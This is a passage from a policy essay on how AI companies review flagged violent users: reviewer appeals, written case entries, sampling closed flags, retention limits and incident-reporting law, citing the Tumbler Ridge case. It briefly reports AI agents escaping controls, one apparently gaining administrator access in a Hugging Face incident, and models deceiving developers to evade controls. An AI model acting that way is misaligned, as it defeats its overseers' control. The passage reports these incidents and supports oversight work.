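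An AI company could give its reviewers something similar. A reviewer who disagreed with a decision would contact a named senior person on duty. This person would have the authority to reverse the decision and would report to a different boss from the original decision-maker. They should be trained in assessing threats, or the company would repeat the problem of Ahmed's office, which had to answer a cable about a country that none of its staff covered. The senior person would read the original conversation and a few sentences from each side, and answer with reasons within perhaps two hours.

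It is harder to say what should happen during those two hours. A company can pause a test of its own model, but with a dangerous user, waiting has the same effect as deciding not to call the police. If the reviewer thinks someone may die within the two hours, the previous section's emergency right to call the police alone should apply. Otherwise, a short wait is reasonable.

Reviewers should also be able to use the channel to object to a referral they think is a mistake. The company should normally wait for the answer before calling the police, because it can't take the call back. If only staff who wanted more action could appeal, the company would correct its missed threats but never its false alarms.

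The workload depends on which decisions staff may appeal. In the invented queue, reviewers keep about 1,070 accounts and dismiss about 99,000. If staff appeal the final decision on 5% of the accounts kept, the senior person must read about 54 cases, which would take 27 hours at half an hour each. Allowing appeals of first dismissals too would add about 990 cases and 495 hours if staff appealed 1% of them. A company would therefore do better to begin by allowing appeals only in cases that someone has already escalated.

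Anonymity would be nearly impossible in such a channel, because when a dozen people have discussed a case, everyone knows who argued for what. The author needs protection from reprisals instead. When a manager asked for objections during the Challenger teleconference, nobody spoke. The company can also make it easier to disagree by asking each reviewer to write down a recommendation before the discussion. This takes a minute or two and does not require anyone to interrupt a senior colleague.

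The company would also need a slower channel. A reviewer who keeps losing appeals for the same reason, for instance because users have not named a date, disagrees with the threshold itself. Changing a threshold affects thousands of people, so a careful answer in six weeks would be better than a hurried one in two hours.

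## What must be written down, and how closed cases are checked

A reviewer who thinks the company's threshold is wrong can't prove it with one lost argument. Several cases in which managers refused for the same reason would be much better evidence, but nobody can collect them unless staff wrote down the reasons at the time.

### What a record is for

A written decision to close a case can be traced to the person who made it. In a 1999 review of experiments on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people who expect to explain a judgement tend to think more carefully about it, provided they don't already know what their audience wants to hear. People who do know often just give the answer their audience wants. A reviewer whose manager likes an empty queue may therefore write a tidy reason for closing a case without thinking any harder about it, so somebody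 outside that manager's team should read some of the entries.

A written record also preserves recommendations that were overruled. Journalists, plaintiffs and OpenAI executives still disagree about who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025. A dated entry listing each person's recommendation would settle most of that dispute, and OpenAI may well have one that it hasn't released.

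Staff can also use a record to connect a new flag with an old one. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, interviewed Mark Follman, the Mother Jones journalist who read large parts of both of Van Rootselaar's accounts. According to Follman, the chatbot advised her to present violence as fiction only after she told it, on the second account, what had happened to the first. She therefore could not have been following that advice in the scenarios staff read on the first account in June. A reviewer who saw what she wrote on the second account about the first could have looked up the earlier case and the argument over it. But Follman says OpenAI won't tell him whether its software ever flagged the second account.

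A similar note might have helped with the Hugging Face warnings. The on-call staff who let the hacking test continue on 27 June 2026 could have written that they would reconsider if anyone found an agent with administrator access. Responders found signs of such access on 5 July. They might not have seen the note, but they could have searched for it.

### What an entry should contain

The entry below is invented. It concerns a user whom reviewers flagged for investigation and whom the company then decided not to report.

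| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence seen | Eleven conversations over nine days, read in full. The user describes shooting his supervisor at a warehouse and asks how quickly police respond. He calls two of the scenes "my story". Nobody has read anything he wrote before January. |
| Estimated probability | Reviewer 8%, investigator 3%. About 0.1% of flagged accounts are dangerous. |
| Threshold applied | Refer to the police at 5% |
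| Recommendations | Reviewer (R. K.), 4 March: refer. Investigator (T. L.), 5 March: do not refer. |
| Who changed it, and why | T. L. The supervisor has the same name as a character in a crime story the user has been drafting since January. |
| Dissent | R. K. thinks the question about police response times does not fit the story. |
| Closed by | T. L. and the duty lead (M. S.), 5 March |
| Reopen if | He names a real workplace, mentions getting a gun, or the software flags him again. |

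The threshold has its own line so that later readers can tell whether a dispute was about the danger or the threshold. R. K. and T. L. disagree about how dangerous the man is, since one puts the danger above the 5% threshold and the other below it. If both had written 3% and R. K. had still wanted to call the police, they would have been disagreeing about whether 5% was the right threshold.

The person closing the case uses the last field to state what would change the decision. This field is the easiest to fill in badly. An entry like "Reopen if new information emerges" could apply to any case, and no software can search for it.

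Later readers also need to know that nobody has rewritten the entry. In *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, the South Korean lawyer 정 (2026) argues that companies should keep the grounds for such a decision, and the chain of people who approved it, in a form nobody can alter. Staff could still correct a mistake by adding a dated line beneath it.

Writing full entries for the roughly 1,070 accounts that reviewers keep in the invented queue would take about 89 hours, at five minutes each. Writing them for all 100,000 flags would take more than 8,000 hours. For first dismissals, a reviewer could instead pick a reason from a short menu, while software saved the reviewer's name, the time and the flagged passages. That would take about 275 hours, at ten seconds each.

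### Estimating missed warnings from a sample

Users don't appeal when a company wrongly closes a flag on them, so the company has to look for these mistakes itself. Suppose reviewers closed 10,000 flags last month. The company picks 400 at random and has experienced staff who took no part in the original decisions read them again. They conclude that reviewers should have escalated 2 of the 400 for investigation. That is 0.5%, so the best estimate is that reviewers wrongly closed about 50 of the 10,000.

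The 95% range around that estimate is roughly 6 to 180. A sample of 400 would contain two or more such mistakes about one time in forty if reviewers had made only 6 in total, and two or fewer about one time in forty if they had made 180. Totals outside the range would make the sample result even less likely.

The range is wide because its width depends mainly on how many mistakes the sample contains, and this one contained only two. One more or one fewer would have moved the estimate to 75 or 25. If staff read 1,600 files and found 8 mistakes, the estimate would still be 50 and the range would narrow to roughly 22 to 98, but this would take four times the work. Even if the 400 files contained no mistakes, there could still be about 75 among the 10,000.

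Sampling by risk finds more mistakes for the same amount of reading. Suppose 1,000 of the closed files have some warning sign, such as a named target or a disagreement between reviewers, and 40 of the 50 mistakes are among them. If staff read 200 of these files and 200 of the other 9,000, they can expect to find about 8 mistakes in the first group and probably none in the second. Each file they read represents 5 files in the risky group or 45 in the other, so the estimated total is 8 × 5 + 0 × 45 = 40. Without these weights, 8 mistakes in 400 files would give an estimate of 200. The company now has eight mistakes to learn from instead of two, and the estimate for the risky group has a range of about 17 to 77.

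But the company knows less about the other 9,000 files than it would have learned from a simple random sample. If it reads 200 of them and finds no mistakes, there could still be up to 135 in that group. If it read 200 every month for a year and found none, the upper limit would fall to about 11 per 9,000, as long as the flags and the reviewers stayed much the same.

Rereaders make mistakes too. In the invented queue, reviewers keep 1% of harmless accounts, so one person rereading 400 harmless files would wrongly escalate about four. Two or three people should therefore independently read any file a rereader would escalate before the company counts it as a missed warning. The company can also plant files it knows deserve escalation, to measure how many the rereaders miss. If they catch only eight out of ten, the estimate of 50 missed warnings rises to about 63. The true figure is probably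 higher, because planted cases tend to be more obvious than real misses.

A wrongly closed flag also doesn't necessarily involve a dangerous person. In the invented queue, only 18 of the roughly 99,000 accounts that reviewers dismiss are dangerous, and a random sample of 400 would have about a one in fourteen chance of including any of them. The sample can therefore show how well reviewers apply the company's rule, but not whether the rule is any good.

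The same method works for false alarms. OpenAI made only about 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, so it could reread all of them rather than a sample and ask the police what they found. Rijo reports that OpenAI said in its October post that referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories. One was about the Brazilian farmer whose lawyer says he is innocent. Because the company chose both examples, readers can learn very little from them about the other referrals.

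OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, would be a good place to publish such estimates. OpenAI reported receiving 10 emergency requests from governments in the second half of 2025 and disclosing data in response to one, but it has published no comparable count of the times its own staff recommended a referral and someone refused.

### Canada's request to reopen old cases

In March 2026 Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, asked Altman to apply OpenAI's new referral standard to old cases. He wanted the company to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether it should go to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

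It is unclear how much of this OpenAI agreed to. Solomon said Altman had accepted the request and told him the reassessments were already under way. OpenAI wouldn't comment to Osman. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* quotes a spokesperson who described stronger referral criteria but did not confirm the company would apply them retroactively. By early December, neither OpenAI nor the government appeared to have published how many cases the company had reopened or how many it had sent to the police.

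In April, Solomon said that the Canadian AI Safety Institute had obtained all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*). Protocols show only what staff are supposed to do, so the institute would need a sample of closed cases to learn what they actually do. It could choose case numbers at random and have independent reviewers read the cases under confidentiality rules, so that no government official had to read users' conversations.

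OpenAI could begin with the accounts it had banned for violence and the cases in which an employee had recommended a referral, then take a random sample of the rest. This may be a better start than rereading a whole year of flags, since 100,000 flags would take 1,000 working days at 100 files a day. It would also show how many accounts besides Van Rootselaar's would meet the new standard for referral to the police.

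Old files also need a different test, based on the current danger. Before referring someone to the police, staff should look for anything more recent and estimate the danger he poses now. A man who wrote furious messages about his employer last spring may have since changed jobs and forgotten the messages, and a police visit a year later could harm him. Solomon's request was one-sided, since it asked OpenAI to find people it should have reported but not people it should have left alone.

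### How aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. That crew reported it and United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

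The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, responded with a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports, under what is now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the names from the reports. If a pilot or controller unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine or suspend them. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

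*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting in nine American industries and calls NASA's aviation reporting system the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that doesn't regulate. Wei and Heim attribute much of its success to NASA's lack of power over airlines. They found that few systems serve both to learn from mistakes and to hold somebody responsible for them, because people who expect a fine don't volunteer information. They suggest that AI may need several systems, each with one purpose.

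An AI engineer who let a misbehaving agent keep running, and noticed before it did any harm, could report the mistake through a system like NASA's. But the FAA's promise protects a pilot from the FAA, and the engineer may be more afraid of an employer, so a company would have to make its own promise not to punish honest reports. Voluntary reports also don't replace the random sample. They can't show how often something happens, because nobody knows how many people kept quiet.

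Public databases of AI incidents contain hardly any near misses, because their material comes largely from news reports and volunteers. OECD's *ChatGPT Misuse Linked to Canadian School Shooting Prompts Calls for AI Safety* (2026) is an AI-generated entry on Tumbler Ridge, dated two weeks after the shooting. The AI Incident Database reproduces OpenAI's letter to Solomon. Both help researchers find the case, but neither could have served as a warning.

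### What the law makes AI companies report

Wei and Heim found that, as of November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted incident-reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI. China's 2023 rules require companies to report illegal content to the government, which has little to do with accidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to document serious incidents and report them to the European AI Office, but an incident qualifies as serious only if it leads to actual harm.

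California's SB 53 comes a little closer to covering near misses. Besides harmful incidents, developers must report when a model deceives them to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. They do not otherwise have to report an agent that escapes its controls without hurting anyone. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, and from 2027 the state must publish an anonymised yearly summary. But a developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and officials may pass reports to other agencies. Under Wei and Heim's distinction, SB 53 is mainly a system for accountability.

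Some proposals aim to help companies learn from incidents. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI models, with legal protection for outside researchers who find them in good faith. Jen Easterly's weekly council would examine near misses too. OpenAI has started to report some incidents voluntarily. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company's promise to report regularly on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. California's lawsuit may make other companies less willing to do the same.

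None of these duties requires a company to report that it closed a flag on a user who later hurt somebody. A legislature that wanted that information should probably ask for totals and sampling results, without the conversations.

### Records in court

Lawyers have a good reason to dislike the form above. If the man in the warehouse killed his supervisor, a jury would see from the entry that an employee had estimated the danger at 8%, recommended calling the police and been overruled. 정 points out that the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are demanding OpenAI's internal decision records, and describes a paradox in which a company that looks for danger may face more liability than one that never looked.

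Staff who expect this may stop writing things down. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found a similar pattern when they interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators who deal with hacked companies for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). Because the other side in a lawsuit might obtain written findings, lawyers often told investigators not to put their recommendations on paper, or to write no final report, which left the companies with less to learn from.

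Sending everything through the legal department doesn't reliably protect it from disclosure in a lawsuit. In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the facts in them. A related rule protects documents that people prepare because they expect a lawsuit. After the 2019 hack of Capital One, the bank tried to withhold an investigator's report under that rule. In 2020 a court ordered the bank to hand it over, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without a lawsuit. A reviewer's everyday entry would be even harder to protect, and copying in a lawyer wouldn't change its purpose.

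The entry can also help the defence by showing what staff could see at the time, when everybody else is judging them with hindsight. If the company has no entry, the plaintiffs' lawyers will question employees under oath and read their chat messages, which are usually written less carefully. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it can be penalised separately for destroying relevant records.

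These replies are fairly strong for individual cases but weaker for the random samples. A company that estimates it wrongly closed 50 flags last month has created a very damaging document that no law required. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 2005. It kept the safety analyses that hospitals send to approved outside bodies out of most lawsuits, but left the patient's medical record available. A similar law for AI companies could protect the sampling results and leave the case entries open to the courts. Victims would lose some evidence, but much of it would not exist without the protection.

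### How long to keep a harmless person's file

Nearly all flagged accounts belong to harmless people. Keeping every file would create an archive of their worst moments that thieves, curious employees and litigants would have reason to want. In November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to give lawyers for The New York Times 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations for a copyright case that had nothing to do with most of the people who wrote them.

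The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group, objects that mandatory reporting of flagged conversations would require surveillance on a scale that fits badly with the country's Charter of Rights. Keeping flags for a long time makes the surveillance problem worse, even if the company never calls the police. An old flag can also prejudice the next reviewer. If the software flags a crime novelist three times for the same innocent reason, a reviewer who sees only the number of flags may think the evidence is mounting. Reviewers should therefore write down their own estimate before they open the earlier entry, and that entry should explain why a colleague thought the user was harmless.

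Deleting everything quickly would protect these users but end retrospective review. A limit of 90 days would have erased the June 2025 file about five months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It seems better to vary the limit with the seriousness of the case. A company might keep the text of first dismissals for 90 days, long enough to sample them, and then keep only a coded account identifier, the date and the reason for a year. If staff had escalated the case or banned the user, it could keep the important passages for two years and delete the rest. These periods are guesses, and the company should shorten them if old entries rarely help with new flags. A court order to preserve evidence would override them.

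A company can keep case files without letting every reviewer read them. Most reviewers need to know only that an earlier case exists, and can ask its owner for the text. People rereading a sample of closed cases don't need the user's name. Every time someone opens a file, it should be logged, and somebody outside the team should check the log.

### When the form becomes a ritual

In 2009 a study of eight hospitals around the world reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when teams used a safety checklist. Ontario then made its hospitals adopt checklists. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues examined 101 of those hospitals, nearly all of which reported almost perfect compliance. Deaths had gone from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could easily be chance. The first eight hospitals may have had more room to improve, but some Ontario teams also probably ticked the boxes without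 having the conversations the checklist was meant to prompt.

Case entries could also become boilerplate, because a reviewer with 100 files a day will soon find a sentence that always gets past the manager and paste it into each one. A shorter form helps, as does requiring the full version only for escalated cases. The company can also check whether the entries contain any information. Attacks are too rare to test the estimates against, but the company can use more common events, such as an investigator later agreeing or the software flagging the user again within three months. If accounts marked 8% do no worse on these tests than accounts marked 1%, the estimates are uninformative and the company should stop asking for them.

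The last field, which lists the conditions for reopening a case, is easier to check. If a year passes and no case has been reopened because one of these conditions was met, either reviewers are choosing the wrong conditions or nobody is checking whether they have been met.
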